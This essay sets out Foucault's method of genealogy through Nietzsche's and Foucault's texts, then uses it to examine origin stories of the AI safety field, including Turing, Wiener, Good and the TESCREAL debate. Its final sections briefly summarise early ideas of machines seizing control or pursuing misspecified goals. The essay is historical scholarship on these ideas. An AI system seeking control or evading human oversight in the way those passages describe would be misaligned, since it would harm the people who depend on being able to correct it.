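# Foucault's reading of Nietzschean genealogy, and what it can show about AI safety ideas

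## Foucault's essay and the AI safety field

Genealogy, as the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) used the word, is a way of writing the history of something that people value or believe. The genealogist shows how people put it together over time, often by accident, from largely unrelated parts. Foucault (1971) described the method in *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* through a close reading of the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), who had written a genealogy of European morality some eighty years earlier. Foucault's essay is dense and allusive, and hard to follow without some knowledge of Nietzsche's book.

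### Nietzsche's book

In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (November 1887), Nietzsche asked under what conditions people invented the judgments "good" and "evil" and, as a separate question, whether those judgments have helped human beings to flourish or held them back. The second question mattered more to him, and he wrote in the preface that theories about the origin of morality interested him only as one means among many of answering it. Brian Leiter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, takes Nietzsche's basic complaint to be that a single morality for everybody harms the people most capable of greatness. On Leiter's reading, Nietzsche also thinks morality rests on false beliefs, for instance about free will, but that is not his main objection.

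Nietzsche was arguing against a former friend, Paul Rée, whose *The Origin of the Moral Sensations* (1877) had explained morality by its usefulness. He accused Rée of guessing "into the blue" and thought a genealogist's colour should be grey, the colour of what can be documented.

In the first treatise, Nietzsche argues that the word "good" began with the nobles, who applied it to themselves and their way of living and used "bad", almost as an afterthought, for everyone beneath them. He rejects the account on which people first praised unselfish acts because they profited from them, then forgot the reason, and out of habit came to think the acts good in themselves. The people the nobles dominated were too weak to hit back. Out of stored-up resentment (Nietzsche uses the French *ressentiment*), they made a new word, "evil", for the life the nobles led, and "good" came to mean not living like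 that. Belief in free will completed the change, since it let the weak take credit for their weakness as if they had chosen it.

The second treatise is about guilt and conscience. The German word for guilt, *Schuld*, is closely related to *Schulden*, the word for debts, and Nietzsche derives the moral idea from the commercial one. Owing requires the ability to promise, which requires memory, and he holds that early societies made people remember through torture and sacrifice. Bad conscience, in his account, has another source: once people lived enclosed in a peaceful society, their aggressive instincts found no outlet and turned inward. Christianity then joined guilt to debt by positing a God whom nobody can repay. In section 12, Nietzsche tells historians to distinguish a thing's origin from its present use, because whoever gains power over the thing reinterprets it and puts it to a new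 use. Rée broke this rule by treating deterrence as the essence of punishment, when it was a purpose that people added in particular circumstances.

In the third treatise Nietzsche asks why anyone would honour ascetic ideals, the ideals of self-denial. He answers that people can bear suffering as long as it has a meaning. The priest told sufferers that they suffered because they were sinful, and so turned their resentment of the masters against themselves. This made them sicker in the long run, but it kept them from despair by giving their pain a meaning and their will a goal. Nietzsche thinks many modern unbelievers are still caught in the ascetic ideal, because they put the same unconditional faith in science and truth.

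### When Foucault wrote, and what is in the essay

In *Five Modalities of Michel Foucault's Use of Nietzsche's Writings (1959–73)*, Harcourt (2021) says Foucault wrote the essay between 1967 and 1970. It grew out of a rereading of Nietzsche that he began in the summer of 1967. That July he wrote to his partner, Daniel Defert, that he was starting to see why Nietzsche had always fascinated him. He developed the material in two courses at Vincennes, an experimental university centre in Paris, in 1969 and 1970. The essay came out in 1971 in *Hommage à Jean Hyppolite*, a volume honouring the philosopher who had taught Foucault. An English translation appeared in 1977 in the collection *Language, Counter-Memory, Practice*.

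The essay's faithfulness to Nietzsche is disputed. Keith Ansell-Pearson, the editor of Nietzsche's book for Cambridge University Press, objects that Nietzsche opposed only the search for flattering origins, and that he treated the bad conscience as an origin still at work in people today. Foucault partly concedes the point in a footnote, admitting that Nietzsche often uses his different words for "origin" interchangeably. The essay is therefore shaky as a report of Nietzsche's vocabulary, but this matters less if it is read as advice for historians. Foucault himself cared little about being faithful to Nietzsche. In an interview that Harcourt quotes, he said that the only valid tribute to thought like Nietzsche's is "to use it, to deform it".

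Much of what Foucault took over goes back to section 12 of the second treatise, and two terms help in reading it. Teleology is explaining a history by the end it was supposedly heading towards. A surgeon's parents do this when they recall that she bandaged her dolls at four and forget that she also wanted to drive a bus. Foucault's own examples are the eye, which served hunting and warfare before contemplation, and punishment, which people have used to take revenge, compensate victims and spread fear as well as to set an example. Contingency is the fact that something could have turned out otherwise. A couple who met only because one of them missed a train owe their marriage to a contingency, though few people would think that a reason to end it.

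The essay has seven numbered sections. In section 1 Foucault calls genealogy "gray, meticulous, and patiently documentary" and faults Rée for assuming that words had kept their meaning and that desires had always pointed the same way. He also asks historians to record what failed to happen. His example is Plato, who went to Syracuse hoping to guide its ruler but did not become Mohammed, since no new order came of the visit. Section 2 discusses Nietzsche's German words for "origin". Foucault reserves one of them, *Ursprung*, for the origin that genealogists give up, a first moment when a thing already had its essence, perfection and truth.

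The genealogist looks instead for *Herkunft* (descent) and *Entstehung* (emergence). Descent, the subject of section 3, means the many mixed and often accidental sources from which a thing formed. For example, Foucault traces the scholar's pride in objectivity to the scribe with his official papers and the lawyer with his pleadings. He adds that descent also marks the body, through diet, nerves and digestion. Emergence, the subject of section 4, is the moment at which a thing appears or takes a new meaning through a clash of forces. Foucault argues that rules are empty in themselves, so success in history goes to those who can seize a set of rules and turn it against the people who first imposed it.

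Section 5 compares genealogy with what historians ordinarily do. Foucault borrows Nietzsche's phrase *wirkliche Historie*, "effective history", for history written without constants, goals or a standpoint outside time. Even the human body is not constant, since work, rest, food and moral laws all shape it. On this view, an event is a reversal in a relationship of forces more than it is a treaty or a battle. This happens, for example, when one group takes over a vocabulary and turns it against those who used it before. Effective historians also admit they have a perspective, which most historians try hard to hide.

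In section 6, Foucault applies genealogy to historians themselves. He traces their descent to the demagogue, who flatters the crowd by telling it that nobody is greater than it is. He places the emergence of their discipline in nineteenth-century Europe, which he thinks had no monuments of its own and so stared at other people's. He argues that history can serve the genealogist only if someone seizes it and turns it against these beginnings. He cites no documents for either the descent or the emergence, only Nietzsche, which falls short of the "relentless erudition" he demands in section 1.

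In section 7, Foucault sets out three uses of history, each inverting a kind of history that Nietzsche described in 1874. Monumental history venerates great deeds, and the genealogist parodies it by trying on so many heroic masks that none of them convinces. Antiquarian history looks for the roots of an identity, but the genealogist finds a mixture rather than a single identity. Critical history judges the past by the truths of the present. Foucault's inversion of it is the most radical of the three, because he wants inquirers to examine their own will to know and to find instinct, passion and malice in it. He concludes that all knowledge rests on injustice. A historian can use the rest of the essay without accepting this conclusion, and probably should, because someone who accepted it in full would struggle to say why anybody ought to believe the resulting history.

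### AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, study how a model's internal computations lead to its answers, look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, and draft proposals for governments. Some of the work is pure argument, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument that advanced systems with very different goals would still tend to accumulate resources, which could bring them into conflict with people. One part of the field grew out of concern about human extinction or loss of control over AI, and its members often speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential.

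Many of the people in that part came from two overlapping communities. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good, has also supplied much of the field's money. The rationalist community is the network around the online forum LessWrong, whose members developed many of the early arguments about AI risk. Both communities are part of a dispute over the field's origins. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group rationalism and effective altruism with five other ideologies under the name TESCREAL. They trace these ideologies to eugenics and hold them responsible for the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). People who think the arguments about AI risk stand on their own merits tend to tell the history differently.

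There is no agreement on the field's boundaries either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three ways of drawing them:

- On the Safety Conception, which they defend, a research project belongs to the field just in case it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy then counts.
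- On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems.
- On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying and managing hazards in engineered systems. This leaves out arguments like Bostrom's, and some proposals for regulation as well.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that people in the field often say they accept the Safety Conception but act on one of its rivals. Their example is the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which defines the field in terms of harmful consequences in general and then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks. They prefer the Safety Conception because it explains why anomaly detection and philosophical work on power-seeking belong to one field. They also expect it to reduce harm, since a narrower concept can lead funders and policymakers to neglect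 useful research.

Those are reasons for adopting a concept, but a historian needs something else from a definition. Nietzsche wrote in the second treatise that only what has no history can be defined, and AI safety seems to be an example. If different groups have used the name for different projects, no single definition will fit everything they did. The choice of definition also largely determines where a historian looks for the field's origins. Someone who starts from the Engineering Conception will look among the people who studied failures in machines, while someone who starts from the Catastrophic Conception will look at the forums and the funders. The part of the field concerned with extinction suits Foucault's method particularly well, because its spread through particular texts, communities and funders is well documented.

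### The procedure

Foucault's essay contains most of a usable method, although he did not set it out as a list of steps. Of the six steps listed here, the fourth and sixth go beyond the essay to fill two gaps. Foucault asserts that accidents gave rise to things people still value, but he offers no test of whether a given accident made a difference; his remark about Plato is the nearest he comes to one. He also claims that an account of morality's origin has value as a critique once it stops being pious, but he does not argue for this.

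1. Refuse the origin. Give up the search for a first moment at which the idea was already whole, and treat any story about such a moment as a claim to check.
2. Trace descent. Follow the idea back into the mixed sources from which people assembled it, including the embarrassing and the trivial ones.
3. Find emergence. Look for the conflicts in which some group took the idea over or gave an old word a new meaning.
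4. Test the contingency. For each accident, patron or institution that seems to have mattered, ask what would probably have happened without it, and look for evidence, such as people elsewhere reaching the same idea independently.
5. State one's own standpoint: where the historian writes from, and what he or she would like to find.
6. Decide what follows. Ask whether the history gives anyone a reason to think differently about the idea. To treat where a belief came from as if that settled whether it is true is the genetic fallacy, so the step from history to verdict needs an argument of its own.

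## Giving up the search for an origin

The first step of the procedure is to give up the search for an origin. Foucault devotes the first two sections of the essay to this step, beginning with an example of someone getting it wrong.

### Rée's mistake

Paul Rée's book on the moral sensations provoked Nietzsche into writing his own. Nietzsche called Rée's theories English, and they did owe a great deal to Darwin and British moral philosophy, though Rée came from a Jewish family in Pomerania and never lived in England. Stevens (2003), in *On the Morals of Genealogy*, quotes enough of Rée's book to show its argument. Rée took it as proved that human beings had evolved from apes by natural selection, and invited readers who doubted this to leave the book unread. He thought people call good whatever helps the species survive and evil whatever tends to destroy it. For example, he argued that people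 first called cruelty bad because it hurt others, and kept the word out of habit after forgetting why.

Rée's account includes some history, since people forget things. But in it the word "bad" always stands for harm to others, whether or not the people using it know that. Foucault says Rée assumed that words and desires had stayed the same and that ideas had kept their logic. Rée's argument needs all three assumptions. If some group had taken over the word "bad" and used it for something else, the old link with harm would no longer explain what people mean by it. If people had at times wanted glory or salvation more than safety, usefulness would not explain what they praised. And if a rule had stayed in place while its justification changed several times, there would be no reason to call the earliest justification the real one.

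Emmanuel Salanskis (2023) points out in *Sur un Foucault authentiquement nietzschéen, ou comment utiliser généalogiquement les mots* that believing in evolution does not prevent this mistake. He compares Rée with Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who built an ethics on the theory of evolution. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer thought he could state "the essential meaning" of good and bad, and Nietzsche summarized his view as holding that the good is whatever has always proved useful. On Salanskis's reading, both Rée and Spencer projected a modern moral vocabulary onto the past, though they seemed to be writing history.

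Nietzsche's remedy was to trace the history of the words. *Schlecht*, the modern German for "bad", once described the plain, common man and implied no blame. The Greek *agathos*, "good", first meant well-born. Another Greek word, *esthlos*, which the poet Theognis used as a term of moral praise in the sixth century BC, is now forgotten. Salanskis calls this method Nietzsche's linguistic thread. A word that survives while its sense changes will mislead a careless historian, but a careful one can follow it from text to text and see where the sense changed. This method can show that *agathos* changed its meaning, but not that resentful slaves changed it, and Nietzsche has much less evidence for that part of his story.

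Foucault concludes from Rée's failure that genealogists should look in places that seem to have no history, such as love, conscience and the instincts. Nietzsche had complained in *The Gay Science* that nobody had written a history of love, envy, conscience or cruelty. When genealogists find the same feeling at several dates, they should treat each occurrence as a separate scene and ask what part the feeling played in it, rather than link them into a gradual development. At this point in the essay, Foucault objects only to the search for origins, not to ordinary scholarship.

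### Three assumptions about origins

In section 2, Foucault examines in turn the assumptions that a thing had its essence, its perfection and its truth at its *Ursprung*, or origin. Esperanto has a known inventor and a first textbook, published in 1887, but its inventor built it from pieces of existing European languages. A historian can report the date and the inventor without making any of these assumptions, and so without searching for an origin in Foucault's sense.

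Foucault denies that things have an essence that was there from the start. He says that they have no essence, or that people made it piece by piece out of materials foreign to it. Historians therefore can't treat later changes as disguises and remove them to find what he calls "that which was already there". His example is reason. Drawing on Nietzsche's *The Dawn* and *Human, All Too Human*, he says that reason came about by chance, and that devotion to truth and the precision of scientific methods grew out of scholars' hatred of one another, their endless arguments and their competitiveness. He does not describe the mechanism, but it is easy to imagine one. A scholar who wants to humiliate a rival looks for errors in the rival's evidence, and the rival, who expects this, checks it first. After a few generations everybody checks their evidence, and students learn to do so even if they feel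 no hatred for other scholars.

This is a good argument against the idea that reason was a faculty already present in human nature that only had to emerge. It is not an argument against the methods, which may be better for having developed among people who were looking for mistakes. It also doesn't prove the stronger of Foucault's two claims, that things have no essence at all. People assembled the bicycle from existing parts, and it is still fairly clear what a bicycle is. The weaker claim, that people assembled things this way, is enough for a historian. Foucault also repeats Nietzsche's remark that liberty is an invention of the ruling classes, but the only support he offers is one aphorism.

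Foucault says that historical beginnings are low, in a way that makes later grandeur look silly. He considers the belief that things were most perfect at their birth a leftover from religion. People picture a thing as it left its creator's hands, before the Fall, and tell its story like a poem about the birth of the gods. He quotes Nietzsche's aphorism that people used to awaken a sense of human sovereignty by pointing to man's divine birth, but can no longer do so because "a monkey stands at the entrance". Foucault treats religion similarly. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer had traced it to a metaphysical feeling about the hereafter, while Nietzsche called it an invention, a sleight of hand.

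Our descent from apes means we cannot infer humanity's present rank from a noble birth, but it does not make human dignity a fraud. A genealogist may also come to expect a shameful beginning every time, and so decide the answer before looking in the archive. Foucault comes close to this when he says that descent can never be pious. But some beginnings are decent. The Red Cross goes back to Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw wounded soldiers lying untended after the battle of Solferino in 1859 and tried to help them. He was in the area only because he hoped to see Napoleon III about a business he had in Algeria. A historian should report this accident, but it does not make the beginning ridiculous.

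The last assumption is that the truth of a thing lies at its origin. People who hold it think that what a thing was and what people said about it once matched, and that later talk has buried the match, leaving scholars with the endless task of recovering it. Foucault says instead that the distant past holds a great multiplication of errors, and that truth came late. He adds, following Nietzsche, that truth is itself a kind of error, one that nobody can refute because the long baking of history has hardened it. He then sketches a history of truth taken from Nietzsche's *Twilight of the Idols*. At first the wise could reach the truth. Then pious men moved it to another world, out of reach, where it served to console people and to command them, and in the end people threw it out as useless.

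Accepted in full, this claim undermines the rest of the section. If every truth is a hardened error, so are the statement that scholars hated one another and the fact about human ancestry that put the monkey at the entrance. Nietzsche may have had a reason for going so far. Hans Sluga argues in *I am simply a Nietzschean* that tracing modern morality to resentment was not enough for Nietzsche's purpose, because somebody could still reply that the moral values were true. To rule out that reply, Nietzsche also needed a history of the concept of truth. A historian with more modest aims needs only the smaller claim that the first statement of an idea has no special authority over what the idea means or whether it is right, since the first person to have an idea has often misunderstood it.

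People can give up one of these assumptions and keep another. An American lawyer may know that the drafters of the Constitution struck bargains, some of them shameful, and so not believe that the document was originally perfect. The same lawyer may still hold that its meaning became fixed at ratification and that judges should recover it. There are respectable arguments for that as a rule for judges, but they concern who should have the power to change the law. They do not show that words in general keep their original meaning.

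### Whether the distinction is Nietzsche's

Foucault presents all this as Nietzsche's teaching and bases it on a difference between German words. He finds two uses of *Ursprung* (origin) in Nietzsche. In one, the word carries no special weight and alternates with *Herkunft* (descent) and *Entstehung* (emergence). In the other, Nietzsche stresses it. At the start of *Human, All Too Human*, for instance, he contrasts the miraculous origin (*Wunderursprung*) that metaphysicians look for with historical philosophy's questions about *Herkunft* and beginnings.

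The most important evidence comes from the preface to the *Genealogy*, where Nietzsche uses *Herkunft* for the subject of his own book. He uses *Ursprung* for Rée's work and for a question from his own youth, whether God was to blame for the origin of evil. He calls his earlier ideas about morality, justice and punishment *Herkunft* hypotheses, although he had used *Ursprung* for the same topics in the earlier books. Foucault infers that in 1887 Nietzsche wanted to draw a contrast that he had not drawn ten years before.

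Foucault's reading is clever, but he takes most of it back himself. He says that Nietzsche returns to a neutral use of *Herkunft* and *Ursprung* before the preface ends, so the contrast lasts only a few pages. In a note, Foucault also lists six sections of the main text where the two words are interchangeable. He then says that Nietzsche rejects the pursuit of the *Ursprung* at least when he is "truly a genealogist". This claim is very hard to test, because any passage where Nietzsche does look for an *Ursprung* can count as one where he was not truly a genealogist.

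Salanskis points out that in section 16 of the second treatise, Nietzsche introduces his account of bad conscience as a hypothesis about its *Ursprung*. Salanskis concludes that the distinction Foucault describes is nowhere in the book, and that commentators who treat it as Nietzsche's are reading him through Foucault. Foucault's own list of passages includes section 16, but he does not mention that Nietzsche uses the supposedly forbidden word there for his own theory.

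Sluga's objection is nearly the opposite. He thinks *Herkunft* and *Ursprung* differ in meaning, and that Foucault was wrong to call them interchangeable. Nietzsche writes of the long history of the *Herkunft* of responsibility, and Sluga points out that an origin cannot literally have a long history. Elsewhere Nietzsche writes that the feeling of guilt has its *Ursprung* in the oldest relationship between persons, and Sluga says that translating the word as "descent" would distort the sentence. Sluga grants that these observations may not settle much by themselves. They are also weaker evidence against Foucault than he suggests, because Foucault claimed only that the words were interchangeable in many places, and two passages where they are not do not refute that.

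Sluga and Salanskis disagree about whether the distinction exists, but both show Nietzsche seriously looking for an *Ursprung*, which matters more for the method than his vocabulary does. Sluga adds that Nietzsche wanted the complete moral history of mankind, knew that nobody could write it alone, and asked other scholars for help, even proposing an academic essay competition on what etymology could contribute. Foucault never attempted anything on that scale. Each of his genealogies covers one subject in one place and period, such as sexuality in Europe between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Sluga thinks this may be both a strength of Foucault's work and one of its limits.

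Scholars have discussed Foucault's treatment of the word *Ursprung* for some time (John Pizer published an article on it in 1990), but Stevens questions his use of the word "genealogy" itself. She argues that Nietzsche used it as an insult. In 1873 he mocked the theologian David Strauss, a popular writer on Darwin, for wrapping himself in the hairy cloak of "our ape-genealogists". In the *Genealogy* he applies the word to Rée and people like him, whom he calls naïve and, at one point, worthless. He recommends *Historie* (history) to them. Stevens says English readers miss this partly because Walter Kaufmann's translation renders Nietzsche's term for his own hypotheses, *Herkunfts-Hypothesen*, as "genealogical hypotheses". She blames the misreading on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who claimed in 1962 that Nietzsche had created a new concept of genealogy, and then on Foucault, who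 spread the idea.

Foucault read Nietzsche in German, so Kaufmann's English translation did not mislead him. Foucault and Stevens both rest part of their cases on the same phrase. Foucault takes it as evidence that Nietzsche chose the right word for genealogy, while Stevens thinks it shows that Nietzsche avoided the word "genealogy" for his own work. The phrase does not prove either reading, since it is compatible with both.

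Other passages fit Stevens's view less well. Nietzsche recommends the colour grey to the genealogist of morals, which would be odd advice if he thought genealogy worthless. In section 12 of the second treatise he complains of the *bisherigen* genealogists, those up to now, and people who complain this way usually think someone is about to do better. Stevens sees the problem and proposes "hitherto" in place of Kaufmann's "previous", but "hitherto" also allows for better genealogists to come. She concedes that one or two passages, taken alone, leave it unclear whether genealogies need improving or replacing.

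The evidence is thin. *Nietzsche's Genealogy in Its Relation to History and Philosophy* (2022) counts at least 36 uses of the word in all of Nietzsche's writings, including notes and letters, and many of them are only the title of the book. Salanskis's position seems the most reasonable. He holds that Nietzsche thought genealogists of morals already existed, mostly English ones, and that what he added was a historical sense they lacked. If so, Nietzsche was neither the inventor of genealogy, as Deleuze claimed, nor its enemy, as Stevens claims.

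Stevens has a stronger objection to how Foucault read Nietzsche's demand for a real history of morality. Nietzsche was contrasting real history with Rée's guesswork, but Foucault took him to be contrasting it with the work of traditional historians, and built section 5 of the essay on that reading. Sluga makes the same criticism, and adds that the later Nietzsche never connected genealogy, as Foucault does in section 7, with the three kinds of history he had described in 1874. *Nietzsche's Genealogy in Its Relation to History and Philosophy* defends the connection, on the ground that the genealogy of the 1880s grew, with some limitations, out of a combination of those three kinds.

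Another disagreement affects the method directly. In a late essay, Foucault said that genealogical critique would uncover the contingency that has made us what we are. Salanskis doubts that Nietzsche could have accepted this, because Nietzsche preached the love of fate and, in Salanskis's view, denied in the first treatise that anything could have gone otherwise. Salanskis distinguishes contingency from chance. Darwin wrote of chance variations but explained that he meant only that their causes were unknown. Something can happen without any purpose and still be inevitable. So a genealogist who shows that nobody planned a belief has not thereby shown that people could have ended up without it.

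### Whether the method survives

The case for Foucault does not depend on the two German words. Salanskis rejects the distinction but still calls Foucault an authentic Nietzschean, because he understood what Nietzsche had done with words in the first treatise and went on to do it himself. In his 1976 lectures, Foucault noticed that French writers around 1700 used "nation" in a sense now lost. A nation in this sense needed no common territory or state, and the nobility could be one nation facing others inside the same kingdom. By following the word, he found a long line of French historians who had explained their country as a struggle between two peoples. Two years later he noticed that in the sixteenth century one could "govern" a household, children or a convent, and he worked from there towards a history of the modern state. He avoided Rée's mistake both times, because he did not start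 from a definition of the nation or the state and look for early examples of it. These two histories are better evidence for the method than anything in the essay.

Harcourt offers a bolder defence in *The Illusion of Influence*, denying that Foucault was a Nietzschean at all. He says Foucault studied Nietzsche's writings in the way he studied madness or prisons, and used Nietzsche's many words for "origin" as a laboratory. In the essay, Harcourt argues, Foucault was most interested in one of those words, *Erfindung* (invention), because he wanted to argue that people had invented knowledge. Harcourt also reports that Foucault at first called his new method "dynastic" and only later "genealogy". On this view it hardly matters whether Foucault got Nietzsche right. Ernani Chaves, who worked on the preparatory notes in the French national library, takes a similar line in *Nos arquivos de Foucault*.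 He thinks the word study gives fruitful access to Nietzsche whatever its accuracy. Chaves also advises using the French text of 1994, which the editors checked against the manuscript and which gives fuller references to Nietzsche than the 1971 printing.

Harcourt's defence has a drawback. Section 2 of Foucault's essay begins, "In Nietzsche, we find two uses of the word", which is a claim about Nietzsche's books and is either accurate or not. If the whole essay was an experiment, Foucault cannot also rely on Nietzsche's authority for the results, yet he does so constantly. By Sluga's count, the essay has more than sixty references to Nietzsche and few to anyone else. Without that authority, each of the claims about origins needs its own support.

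Most of Foucault's claims about origins can be checked against evidence. Dictionaries and archives show that words often change their meanings, and historians can look into whether a thing was whole at the start, case by case. But his blanket ban on looking for beginnings should be dropped, because it rested on the mistaken idea that Nietzsche avoided them. Nietzsche was right to look for them. He looked for the beginning of guilt and thought he had found it in debt, but he did not suppose that guilt was purer or truer when it was about money. Sluga himself allows that Foucault was right to separate loaded ideas of origin from less loaded ones. His example is the believer who says that the Ten Commandments come from God in order to show that they bind us. This leaves a rule that is narrower than Foucault's and easier to follow. A historian may look for the first appearance of a thing, provided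 that nothing about its essence, worth or truth depends on the answer.

Stevens would still object to the name. "Genealogy" means a family tree, she says, and people draw up family trees because they think their ancestors reveal something essential about who they are. Foucault gave the word nearly the reverse meaning and presented it as Nietzsche's. She is right that this has caused confusion, but her appeal to what the word has always meant fits poorly with Nietzsche's view that whoever gains power over a thing gives it a new use. She also mocks handbooks that break genealogy into steps, because they teach students to defer to Foucault. Her warning is fair, and the way to heed it is to keep only the steps that one could defend to somebody who had never heard of him.

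### Signs that a history is still looking for an origin

Authors rarely say they are looking for an origin, and many, like Rée, believe they are being strictly historical when they do it. The following signs of such a search are reasons to go back to the documents, though none of them proves a history wrong.

- The main word means the same thing throughout. A history of democracy that runs from Athens to the modern ballot box, with a few interruptions, skips the centuries in which most educated writers used the word as a term of abuse. It helps to find out what people at each date called the thing, and what else they used the word for.
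- Earlier people appear as forerunners. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines, but his notebooks went largely unpublished for centuries, so he can hardly have taught the people who built aircraft. "Ahead of his time" usually means that the historian has joined two dates with a line that nobody travelled.
- There is a founding scene with a place, a date and a hero, and it suits the people who tell it. In 1907 a commission on the beginnings of baseball announced that Abner Doubleday had invented the game at Cooperstown, New York, in 1839. Its backers had wanted an American origin rather than an English one. Historians have since rejected the story.
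- Later changes count as corruption, and reformers promise a return. For much of the twentieth century, Olympic officials defended amateurism as the spirit of the ancient games, although Greek athletes competed for valuable prizes. Words such as "betrayed", "diluted" and "lost its way" are worth underlining.
- One motive explains everything. Rée's was usefulness. Hostile histories do the same with money or power, and a writer who says what a movement was "really" about from the first day is as committed to an essence as any admirer.
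- The story stops at a disgraceful beginning, as though nothing that happened afterwards could matter. A shameful origin is still an origin, and the people who inherited the idea may have changed it a good deal.
- Nothing fails. There are no rival versions, no abandoned projects and no occasions, like Plato's visit to Syracuse, when the thing might have happened and did not.
- An argument about what to do now ends with a quotation from a founder. The quotation may be accurate and even wise, but it shows what the founder thought, and the people arguing still have to say why that should decide the matter.

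## Checking the origin stories told about AI safety

Sympathetic writers tend to start the history of AI safety with a few eminent mathematicians who wondered, in the early years of computing, whether humans could stay in charge of thinking machines. Hostile writers tend to start it with the eugenics movement. A reader who accepts either beginning is already inclined to admire or distrust the field.

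### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave a talk in Manchester around 1951 called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He argued that once machines could learn to think, they would soon surpass us, since they would not die and could improve by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people would have to expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). He did not sound alarmed and offered no remedy. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, he added that even if people kept control of the machines, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

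Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in 1960. One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its own programmer at draughts. He argued that such a machine may act faster than its operators can follow, so they may notice a mistake too late to stop it. They should therefore be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Wiener had nuclear war in mind, and warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, replied there a few months later that a machine has no will and can only carry out the intentions of the people who program it.

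I. J. Good, a statistician who had been Turing's assistant at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers on AI safety quote him for that proviso. But Good opened the paper by saying that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early, and he spent most of it on how to do so. He later changed his mind, and in autobiographical notes from 1998 he suspected that "survival" in that sentence should have been "extinction".

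Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, place this early period in the first of three eras, a time of speculation that lasted until about 2000. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom began to use decision theory to reason more formally about machines that pursue goals. Since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the field has gained money and researchers, and much of the work has become experimental. Burden and colleagues call the early speculations the "nascent stirrings of the alignment problem", meaning the problem of getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. In their account, the field matures over the three eras into a rigorous academic discipline.

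Part of this history is well supported. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, drew heavily on Good in a 1993 essay that popularized the word "singularity" and raised the possibility of human extinction. People worried about AI later read Vinge, so Good did influence them, at least indirectly.

Turing's place in the story is less well supported. Burden and colleagues cite his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he admits that he has no very convincing arguments for his views and defends conjecture as a guide to research. Those views concern whether machines could think, not whether they would be dangerous. In the same paper, Turing discusses the fear that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, but he thought it needed consolation more than refutation and suggested looking for that consolation in the transmigration of souls. The 1951 talk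 would have been a better source. Burden and colleagues also leave Wiener out of their account of the early period, although his warning about purposes is closer to the alignment problem than anything in Turing or Good.

Other writers have since included Wiener in the history of AI safety. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, quotes Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019). The quotation shows that Russell found the warning apt, but not that he, or anyone who set up the field around 2000, got the idea from Wiener. To claim that, a historian would need evidence that they had read him.

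The phrase "nascent stirrings" also implies that the alignment problem already existed in 1965 and was developing toward its present form, which is teleology. In their own time, the three men were doing different things. Turing was teasing people who thought machine intelligence impossible or indecent, which is why his title includes the word "heretical". Wiener was worried about automation and the military, and in 1947 he had publicly refused to help with research on guided missiles. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built. Someone who reads them only as forerunners will notice Good's sentence about docility and skip his sentence about building the machine early.

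Burden and colleagues also go further back, to *Frankenstein* and to Butler's article *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), and describe the alignment problem as a refinement of the old fear that our creations will turn on us. But Mary Shelley's creature turns on its maker after he abandons it, which makes the novel a story about neglect more than about a badly chosen goal. Butler ended his article by calling for the destruction of every machine. The remark that gives the field its most distinguished founder, Turing, leads back to Butler's *Erewhon*, a satirical comic novel. This low beginning doesn't weaken Turing's reasoning, but it does make it harder to invoke his name solemnly.

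Burden and colleagues call the early ideas about AI risk purely speculative and find it reasonable that the astronomer Martin Rees doubted them, so they are not asking anyone to believe in AI risk because Turing did. They also report that Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build advanced AI and turned to the dangers later. The language of growing up tends to hide this sharp change of purpose.

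### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres tell the opposite story in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024), where they ask why so many AI researchers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an obvious goal. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says in its own text of the same title that the values behind that goal are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Gebru and Torres argue that, as a result, the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

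The original thesis is about the wish to build a machine, but some later writers have turned it into one about the fear of that machine. For example, *Whose Safety?* (2026) presents Gebru and Torres as tracing the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement to eugenics. This has some basis, since Torres treats the people who race to build AGI and those who expect it to kill everyone as two schools within one movement, and both Gebru and Torres think companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Still, a history of the fear needs different documents from a history of the wish. Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI, but evidence about why he wanted to create a successor to humanity does not explain why Wiener, or Good in later life, was afraid of one.

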